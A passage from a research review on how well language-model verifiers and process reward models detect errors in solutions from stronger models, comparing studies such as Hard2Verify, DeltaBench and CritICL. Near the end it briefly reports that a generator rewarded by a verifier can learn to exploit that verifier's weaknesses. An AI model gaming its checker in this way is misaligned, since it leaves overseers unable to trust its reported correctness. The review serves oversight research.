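| 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4. | There are 25 multiples of 4. |
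| 2 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | There are 16 multiples of 6. |
| 3 | Eight numbers, such as 12, are in both groups and should count only once. | Neither 4 nor 6 divides the other, so no number is in both groups. |
| 4 | The total is 25 + 16 = 41. | The total is 25 + 16 = 41. |

Both solutions count eight numbers twice and get 41. In the first, step 4 doesn't account for what step 3 established, and a verifier can see this by comparing the two lines. In the second, step 4 follows from step 3, but step 3 is false. To reject this solution, a verifier has to notice that, for example by thinking of 12 as a counterexample.

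Two real solutions in the study differ in much the same way. The problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then included that case in the total and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the correct answer. GPT-4o claimed early on that both numbers must be odd, and so got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim in its explanation, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's solution.

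The strongest models in the study by Pandit and colleagues can make even subtler errors. On one Olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Human annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and failure to give a final answer. The share of wrong solutions containing any of these errors was smaller for stronger generators. Other researchers also found a decline in arithmetic and sign errors in stronger models.

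The counts depend on GPT-4.1-mini's ability to notice mistakes in a text, and that ability in language models is part of what the study set out to explain. If GPT-4.1-mini also overlooks contradictions in well-written solutions, surface errors will seem to decline faster than they do. The problem may be small, because its task was narrower than full verification. It was told that each solution was wrong and only had to look for one kind of flaw at a time.

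The counts also show only that generators with fewer surface errors make errors that are harder to detect. Stronger generators differ in other ways that could explain this, such as how clearly they write. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single generator and compare how often verifiers reject those with and without surface errors.

### Other explanations

Some of the stronger model's recorded errors may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. A verifier that correctly accepts these answers gets a lower true negative rate. Restricting the comparison to problems that every generator sometimes failed makes this worse, because a faulty key makes generators appear to fail and so tends to keep the problem in the comparison.

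Even so, faulty keys are unlikely to explain most of the fall. If Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of real errors from either generator and accepted every correct answer that the key marks wrong, faulty keys would have to account for three quarters of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors to bring the rejection rate down to 17%. Zhou and colleagues also used other programs and two language models to recheck mathematics answers that their grading program had marked wrong, which should have removed many grading mistakes. The labels from Pandit and colleagues don't depend on an answer key's final answer.

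A second possibility is that verifiers favour solutions like their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, while Llama-3.1-8B comes from a different one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine test sets and found that more accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. It also found that the more similar two models' solutions were in meaning, the more often one model accepted the other's errors, even when the models came from different families.

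The contrast between 68% and 17% is therefore probably larger than it would be with a verifier unrelated to either generator. But similarity can't easily explain the whole pattern. GPT-4o belongs to a different family from the other 14 models, and its true negative rate also fell sharply as generators became stronger. Nearly all verifiers also had more trouble with the errors of strong generators than with those of weak ones. If similarity were the main cause, weak verifiers should have had the most trouble with the errors of weak generators.

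A third possibility is that the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they will accept a wrong answer that matches their own. On a question with three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong option would reject every correct solution and accept about half of the wrong solutions, if these were spread evenly over the two wrong options. The average of its true positive and true negative rates would be 25%, whereas random verdicts would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest questions about logic and written passages.

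The leaderboard comparisons showed that strong models tend to give the same wrong answers, so shared misconceptions may explain part of the fall. They can't explain the case of the two primes, where the verifier could find the right answer but still accepted the wrong one. To measure how much shared misconceptions contribute, researchers would need to compare each accepted wrong answer with the answer the verifier gives when it solves the problem alone.

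Shared misconceptions also affect whether repeated checking helps. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems in which a solution must pass several checks. If a verifier has a true negative rate of 17%, every wrong solution might have a 17% chance of rejection at each check. Ten independent checks would then let through only about 16% of wrong solutions, but a verifier that accepts correct solutions 95% of the time would also reject about 40% of the correct ones. Alternatively, the verifier might always reject the same 17% of wrong solutions and always accept the rest, so ten checks would let through 83%, the same as one check. Zhou and colleagues collected one verdict per solution at temperature zero, so their main results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

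### What the additional checks rule out

The main experiment used verifiers that write a short explanation. Zhou and colleagues repeated it with two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict. Both still caught a smaller share of errors from stronger generators, though the drop was apparently smaller than for the other verifiers. Unlike those verifiers, they also caught errors more often on easier problems.

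The trend also held on mathematics problems for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than any of the original open ones. It held under different prompts too. Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate fell as generators became stronger, both with a prompt asking it to check the solution step by step and with one telling it to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution.

These checks make it unlikely that the trend comes only from brief verification, small verifiers or one unusual prompt. They do less to rule out a preference for similar solutions, because all the added verifiers and several of the strong generators are Qwen models. The checks also changed the verifier but not the generators, so the study doesn't show how well verifiers catch the errors of models that reason at length. All of the study's models date from 2024 or 2025.

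### How much a stronger verifier helps

A verifier's own problem-solving ability matters, but how much depends on the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty as the average success rate of the 15 models, and scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Over all problems, balanced accuracy rose nearly linearly with the verifier's problem-solving ability, but the relationship was quite different when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty.

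On mathematics problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, better solvers were steadily better verifiers. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, compared with about 0.70 for a verifier that solved half of them. On harder mathematics problems, which the models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On hard problems in the other two subject areas, better solvers were almost no better at verifying.

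One reason is that even the best verifiers often can't solve the hardest problems, and they may reject a correct solution because it disagrees with their own wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites the study's finding that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. When GPT-4o was the verifier, 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems contained a mistake in its own solution. In one case, the correct probability was 1/3, but GPT-4o answered 1/5 and rejected the solution.

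Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems (those with an average success rate above 90%), but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1. A verifier that can solve a problem may still miss the flaw in someone else's solution, especially if it follows the solution's reasoning instead of working independently.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that, across several test sets and model families, models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Giving them explicit criteria for judging solutions helped. Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, found that leading models were usually better at checking their own steps than at writing correct ones.

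The type of task could explain part of this disagreement. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, which is much easier than filling in the grid, whereas checking a factual answer requires roughly the same knowledge as giving it.

Very weak verifiers fail by approving almost everything. On the Olympiad-level solutions, published scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. Replacing a verifier this weak with a stronger one can help a lot, and GPT-5 was far better at catching errors.

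A stronger verifier has less of an advantage over a weaker one when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. The gap between their true negative rates narrowed as generators improved, because both verifiers missed more errors. With strong generators, filtering answers with either verifier raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. On questions about logic and written passages, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen rejected slightly more than GPT-4o did.

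### The same error without its visible signs

The true negative rate can fall even if no error becomes harder to detect, because the stronger model may have stopped making the obvious errors but still make the subtle ones that weaker models also made. Many models now check their own work before answering, which would have this effect. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

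Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 with visible signs and 40 without. A verifier uses a check that catches 90% of the visible errors and 20% of the others, so it rejects 62 in total. Now suppose the model runs the same kind of check on its own work and corrects the errors it finds, leaving 6 visible errors and 32 others. If the verifier catches the same percentages of these, it rejects about 12 of the 38, or 31%. Its true negative rate has halved, although the model makes no new errors and each remaining error is as hard to detect as before.

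The stronger model may instead make the same type of error but present it more coherently, as the two solutions to the counting problem illustrate. An annotator could reasonably label both solutions as double counting, and an error catalogue would then show no change between the models. But a verifier trained to detect contradictions between steps would catch only the first solution's error.

Counting the errors that get past the verifier would help distinguish these possibilities. If the stronger model differs only in making fewer obvious errors, the number of undetected errors on a fixed set of problems should not rise. The verifier's true negative rate is 68% for the weaker model and 17% for the stronger one, so the share of errors that go undetected rises from 32% to 83%. The number of undetected errors would fall only if the stronger model made at least 61% fewer errors overall. Zhou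 and colleagues designed their comparison to measure detection on matched problems, so it doesn't show how these totals change. Researchers could find out by running the same verifier on every solution from both models, then labelling the undetected errors by type and by whether a reader could see them without solving the problem.

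## Whether errors collected from weaker models help to supervise stronger ones

Most of the verifiers in the previous section were general language models with no special training on errors. A developer with a catalogue of an older model's errors could show some of them to a newer model before it answers, or train a verifier on them. Examples in a prompt can help if the two models make broadly similar types of error, even on different problems. A verifier needs more than this broad similarity, because it has to find the error in the newer model's own writing.

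### Showing a stronger model the mistakes of weaker ones

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger model does better after reading critiques of weaker models' mistakes. They had three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, write five solutions to each of about 15,000 training questions from GSM8K and MATH, and kept the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini gave each wrong solution up to five error labels, such as using the wrong formula or skipping a logical step, and wrote a short critique explaining the main mistake and how to fix it. The researchers merged labels with similar meanings.

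The researchers then counted which labels were most common among the small models' errors. A program ranked the stored solutions by how many of these labels they had and chose five, preferring solutions that added a label not yet covered. The larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, received these five wrong solutions with their questions and critiques, followed by the new question. In another version, the larger model first predicted which types of error the new question might cause, and the program searched for examples of those.

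In one of their questions, a model had to find the difference between the largest and smallest of 3/7, 4/3, 11/8 and 6/16. It took 4/3 to be the largest and answered 23/24, but 11/8 is larger and the correct answer is 1. Searching for similar questions would mostly find other fraction problems, but matching by error type found a geometry problem in which a model had picked the wrong region as the largest.

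The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy with the same five critiques for every question. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions. GSM8K and MATH together make up half of the average, and the three competitions make up the other half.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.5% | 63.2% | 20.5% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 45.8% |
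| Five fixed correct examples | 93.8% | 80.5% | 32.0% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over five samples | 95.0% | 83.2% | 35.8% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Five critiques | 95.4% | 84.0% | 35.4% | 26.5% | 24.6% | 59.2% |

Wu and colleagues report improvements of up to 13.4 points over a prompt without examples. Five ordinary correct examples provide 10.5 of those points, and the critiques add the other 2.9. The critiques also add about 2.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, calculated from its results on the separate tests. Letting the model predict its own likely errors worked slightly less well for both models.

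Critiques and majority voting had almost the same accuracy. Critiques scored 0.1 to 0.8 points higher on four tests and 0.4 points lower on the fifth, and only the 0.8-point difference on MATH was statistically significant by itself. Critiques use less compute because the model writes one solution instead of five. On MATH, voting used about 29% more tokens.

The two methods may correct different errors even though their accuracy is similar. Unlike voting, a critique could in principle correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If the critiques did this, combining them with voting should produce a larger gain than either method alone. Wu and colleagues do not report results for that combination or which types of error became rarer.

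### What the improvement depends on

Their explanation is that the same types of error are common in models of the same family. They ranked the error types by frequency and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when it is unrelated. The correlation with the 72-billion-parameter model was 0.79 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the three small models combined. Nine of the ten most common types were the same. The small Llama models matched the large Qwen model much less closely, with a correlation of 0.46 and four of the top ten types in common.

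Broad labels probably account for some of the similarity. The full list of error types includes weak logical reasoning and misunderstanding the problem, which could describe both an obvious blunder and a subtle gap in a proof. GPT-4o-mini may also prefer certain labels, which would make any two profiles look more alike. But it labelled the errors of both families, so its preferences can't explain why profiles matched so much better within a family. Its labels also agreed fairly well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.80 between two people.

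Wu and colleagues found similar error profiles across model sizes within one generation. This seems to conflict with the matrix problems, where sign errors went from common to rare between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, but those two models belong to different generations. Models released together usually share much of their training data and methods, which their successors may not. The similar profiles are therefore weaker evidence that an old catalogue of errors will apply to a new generation.

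Wu and colleagues also replaced the critiques with other examples to test what the critiques contribute. The averages for the 72-billion-parameter model exclude AIME 2024 and weight the other four tests equally.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed correct solutions | 56.8% |
| Wrong solutions without critiques | 57.3% |
| Retrieved correct solutions | 57.4% |
| Critiques not matched to error types | 57.7% |
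| Critiques retrieved with shuffled labels | 57.8% |
| Critiques matched to common error types | 59.9% |

When the labels were shuffled, the program retrieved critiques of more or less arbitrary errors. These gave about a third of the full improvement over fixed correct solutions, so matching the error types seems to account for the other two thirds. In a second experiment, whose scores match those of the 32-billion-parameter model, randomly chosen critiques scored 44.0% on the same four tests, correct solutions 46.4%, and matched critiques 49.3%. Matched critiques did best in both experiments, but arbitrary critiques beat correct solutions only in the first.

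These differences may partly reflect which five examples happened to be in the prompt. The best version used the same critiques for every question, and the significance tests resampled the questions but not the critiques. Even among correct examples, a random choice averaged 55.1% in the main comparison and a fixed choice averaged 56.3%.

Much of the benefit remained when the errors came from a different model family or even a different subject. On three mathematics tests, critiques of small Qwen models' errors raised the large Qwen model's accuracy by 2.8 points compared with correct examples, and critiques of small Llama models' errors raised it by 1.5. The large Llama model gained 2.9 points from Llama critiques and 1.6 from Qwen critiques. On MATH and AMC, the large Qwen model gained 3.4 points from critiques of mathematical errors and 2.1 from critiques of errors on GPQA science questions.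 Some of the critiques may therefore work as general advice, such as checking every condition, that could be drawn from any collection of errors.

The reported accuracies are also hard to reconcile with other results. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, list Qwen2.5-7B at 75.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Wu and colleagues report 42.1% on the full test for the much larger 32-billion-parameter model without examples, and 59.2% with critiques. On those figures, Qwen2.5-7B, which supplied some of the errors, was stronger than the model that learned from them. If an unsuitable prompt or faulty grading lowered Wu and colleagues' scores, part of the gain from any example could come from showing the model how to present its answer. Wu and colleagues also report two different accuracies on MATH for the large Llama model with Llama critiques, 67.2% in one table and 76.1% in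 another. This gap is three times as large as the effect of the critiques.

### Verifiers trained on older models' solutions

Training a process reward model takes far more labelled errors than putting examples in a prompt does. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B then judged every step of each solution 16 times, and the majority judgment became the label. They used about 63,000 of these labelled solutions to train another copy of Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier.

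The verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o with only a prompt. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of wrong solutions in which a verifier finds the first wrong step and the fraction of correct solutions it accepts. A verifier therefore has to do both well to score highly.

A verifier trained on one model's errors can also help to train another. Rahman and colleagues used a version of the verifier that explains its verdicts, and rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for solutions the verifier judged correct. The model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers against a key. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B is smaller than the model that supplied the errors and belongs to the same family, and ProcessBench also consists of Qwen and LLaMA solutions. Neither the training result nor the ProcessBench result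 shows how the verifier would do on a much stronger model.

Two other studies tested existing process reward models on solutions from more capable generators. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DeltaBench from 1,236 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The solutions came from three reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4 divided each solution into sections, about 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues used solutions that GPT-5 and two other leading models wrote for Olympiad-level problems.

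Two of the verifiers in DeltaBench (He et al.) are Llama 3.1 models whose names identify the source of their training data, DeepSeek for one and Mistral for the other. DeltaBench tested the Qwen and Skywork verifiers before OpenAI released GPT-5, so none of these can have learned from GPT-5's errors.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | DeltaBench | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Process reward models* | | | |
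| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| Skywork 7B | | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| *Prompted general models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 30.9 | |
| GPT-4-turbo | | 40.8 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5 | | | 69.7 |

Blank cells are combinations the studies don't report. The ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* columns use the same kind of score. The DeltaBench column instead combines the fraction of wrong sections that a verifier flags with the fraction of flagged sections that are wrong, so its numbers can only be compared with each other.

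The 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored less than half as high on *Hard2Verify* as on ProcessBench. Its published step-level results imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct steps but rejected only about 22% of the wrong ones, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of the mistakes in these proofs.

Training on older solutions still seems to have helped the verifier. On ProcessBench, it scored 17 points higher than the general Qwen2.5-72B model, which was given only a prompt, and on *Hard2Verify* it scored 21 points higher. Between the two tests, the verifier's score fell by 41 points and the general model's by 45. The verifier was built on a model specialized in mathematics, so its lead may not come entirely from the labelled errors. The smaller Qwen verifier also scored well above the general Qwen2.5-7B on both newer tests. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, scored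 far higher than any of the process reward models.

Training on older solutions did not always help. On DeltaBench, the Llama verifier trained on DeepSeek data scored 12.0, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.9 with only a prompt. This may be partly due to the rule for how low a process reward model's score must be to count as an error. He and colleagues flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. They avoided cut-offs taken from older datasets such as ProcessBench because the scores might be distributed differently on long solutions. If the scores followed a normal distribution, their rule would flag about 16% of sections no matter how many were wrong.

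The Skywork verifier shows how much the cut-off can matter. It scored only 2.2 under this rule, yet in 32% of solutions the section it rated lowest contained an error. That figure was 49% for the smaller Qwen verifier and 13% for the Llama verifier with DeepSeek data. Setting a new cut-off with a small sample of the new generator's solutions might therefore recover part of Skywork's loss, but it would help the Llama verifier less.

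### New errors, harder problems or a new format

A verifier trained on old solutions may do badly on new ones because the errors are of new types, the problems are harder, or the solutions have a different format. New types of error require new examples, and harder problems require a more capable verifier, but a change of format might only require rewriting the old examples.

The DeltaBench results give some support to the idea that new error types are responsible. He and colleagues sorted the errors into 23 types and found that most verifiers were best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing strategy errors. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, so a verifier that mainly catches wrong calculations will find few of R1's errors. But the Llama verifier trained on DeepSeek data scored only 22 on calculation errors, even though they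 are a familiar type and the one it recognized best, so new error types can't be its only problem.

Harder problems could explain why trained and general models lost similar amounts on *Hard2Verify*. Gaps in a process reward model's training data would not affect general models such as Qwen2.5-72B or Llama 3.3. Pandit and colleagues also found that verifiers did better on these proofs when they reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-120B's score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. The process reward models in the table give a score without writing out reasoning, so they can't reason for longer. However, the generators in *Hard2Verify* were also stronger than those in ProcessBench, and general verifiers catch fewer errors by stronger generators even on the same problems, as the previous section described.

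*Hard2Verify* also used a different standard for a correct step, with annotators rejecting steps that lacked adequate justification. More than three quarters of its problems are open-ended, compared with about a tenth in ProcessBench, and most of the open-ended ones require a proof. Process reward models that only estimate the chance of a correct final answer are not designed to reject a true claim because its proof is missing.

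The format of the solutions changed most in DeltaBench, because reasoning models backtrack. Suppose the second step of a four-step solution is wrong and the third corrects it. A verifier might score the steps 0.99, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.99. Each score is reasonable, but multiplying them, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives the whole solution a score of 0.09 even though its conclusion is right. A verifier could therefore judge every step well and still reject good solutions, because the product stays low even after a later step corrects the mistake.

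Verifiers may also flag a model's corrections as errors. When Li and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen verifier on their puzzles, it found only 9% of the confirmed unsupported deductions. In one solution it missed a step that contradicted the current assumption, then flagged the later step in which the model correctly ruled that assumption out. If its training solutions seldom contained a retraction, it may have learned to treat signs of doubt as signs of error. It was also a verifier for mathematics, not logic puzzles, which could have contributed to its mistakes.

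On DeltaBench, process reward models scored low at every solution length. Their scores stayed fairly steady as solutions grew longer, so length alone does not seem to explain their low scores. The scores of prompted models, by contrast, fell noticeably between solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and those of 4,000 to 7,000.

None of these studies varied format, difficulty and error type one at a time. To isolate format, researchers could take long solutions with a known error, rewrite them without the abandoned attempts, and see whether verifiers catch the error more often in the short versions. To isolate difficulty, they could give one generator easier and harder problems and keep the format the same. To isolate new error types, they could compare a verifier trained on the old generator's errors with one trained on the new generator's, keeping the number of labels, the problems and the format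 the same.

### Collecting errors from the current model

Training a verifier on the current generator's own solutions would at least partly address all three causes, because the training data would include the new errors, problems and format. Researchers call this on-policy training, as opposed to off-policy training on another model's solutions.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a language model to reason about several solutions and compare them, then used its judgments as rewards to train the generator. They report that training this verifier on-policy worked better than training it off-policy, and better than prompting a model not trained as a verifier, even the larger GPT-OSS-120B. This supports collecting new data for a new model. But off-policy solutions can come from any other model, weaker or stronger, so the result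 doesn't show how much a developer loses by using errors from a weaker predecessor.

New solutions are cheap to generate but expensive to label. Annotating each long solution in DeltaBench cost He and colleagues about $15. At that price, labelling the 64,000 solutions that Rahman and colleagues generated would cost almost $1 million. The developer might have to pay again for each new generator. Olympiad proofs like those in *Hard2Verify* take much longer to check.

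Labelling takes less work when the final answers are known, and Aggarwal and colleagues trained their verifier on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. This approach limits the training data to problems with a reliable answer key and a reliable way to compare answers with it. They found that a widely used rule-based checker often failed when the answers were equations, matrices or other complex expressions. In 168 cases where the checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the key, o3 was right 94% of the time.

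Rahman and colleagues used about a million judgments by Qwen3-32B instead of human labels or answer keys. When they labelled 788 steps by hand, the majority verdicts matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for single judgments. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-14B, the same model that wrote the solutions, lowered the trained verifier's ProcessBench score only from 67.5 to 65.1. A developer might therefore be able to label a new model's solutions without a stronger model.

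This may work less well on the errors that matter most, because a vote can't correct an error that the judge accepts nearly every time. On the Olympiad proofs, Pandit and colleagues found that a vote over as many as 16 brief judgments by GPT-OSS-20B was hardly better than a single judgment. Using the generator to label its own solutions adds another risk, since DeepSeek-R1's score for finding errors on DeltaBench was 36% lower on its own solutions than on other models'. If the labelling model misses the new generator's subtlest errors, it will mark them as correct in the new training data, and the verifier will learn to accept them.

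Even on-policy data can become outdated while the generator is still in training. Rahman and colleagues found that a generator rewarded by a verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Its solutions then become less like the ones the verifier trained on, so the developer has to keep sampling and labelling new ones.

A developer can add new entries without discarding the old ones. When Wu and colleagues mixed critiques of mathematics and science errors, accuracy in each subject stayed within 0.3 points of its level with that subject's critiques alone. The other subject's critiques did little harm because the program could select which ones to use. A verifier trained on every entry might be more sensitive to the mixture.

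All of these methods depend on being able to read a model's steps. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable. If the written reasoning leaves out the step that went wrong, annotators can't catalogue it, even in a recent sample. Finished solutions are a partial alternative. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* are exam-style answers rather than records of the models' private reasoning, and annotators could check each deduction without knowing how the model had found it.
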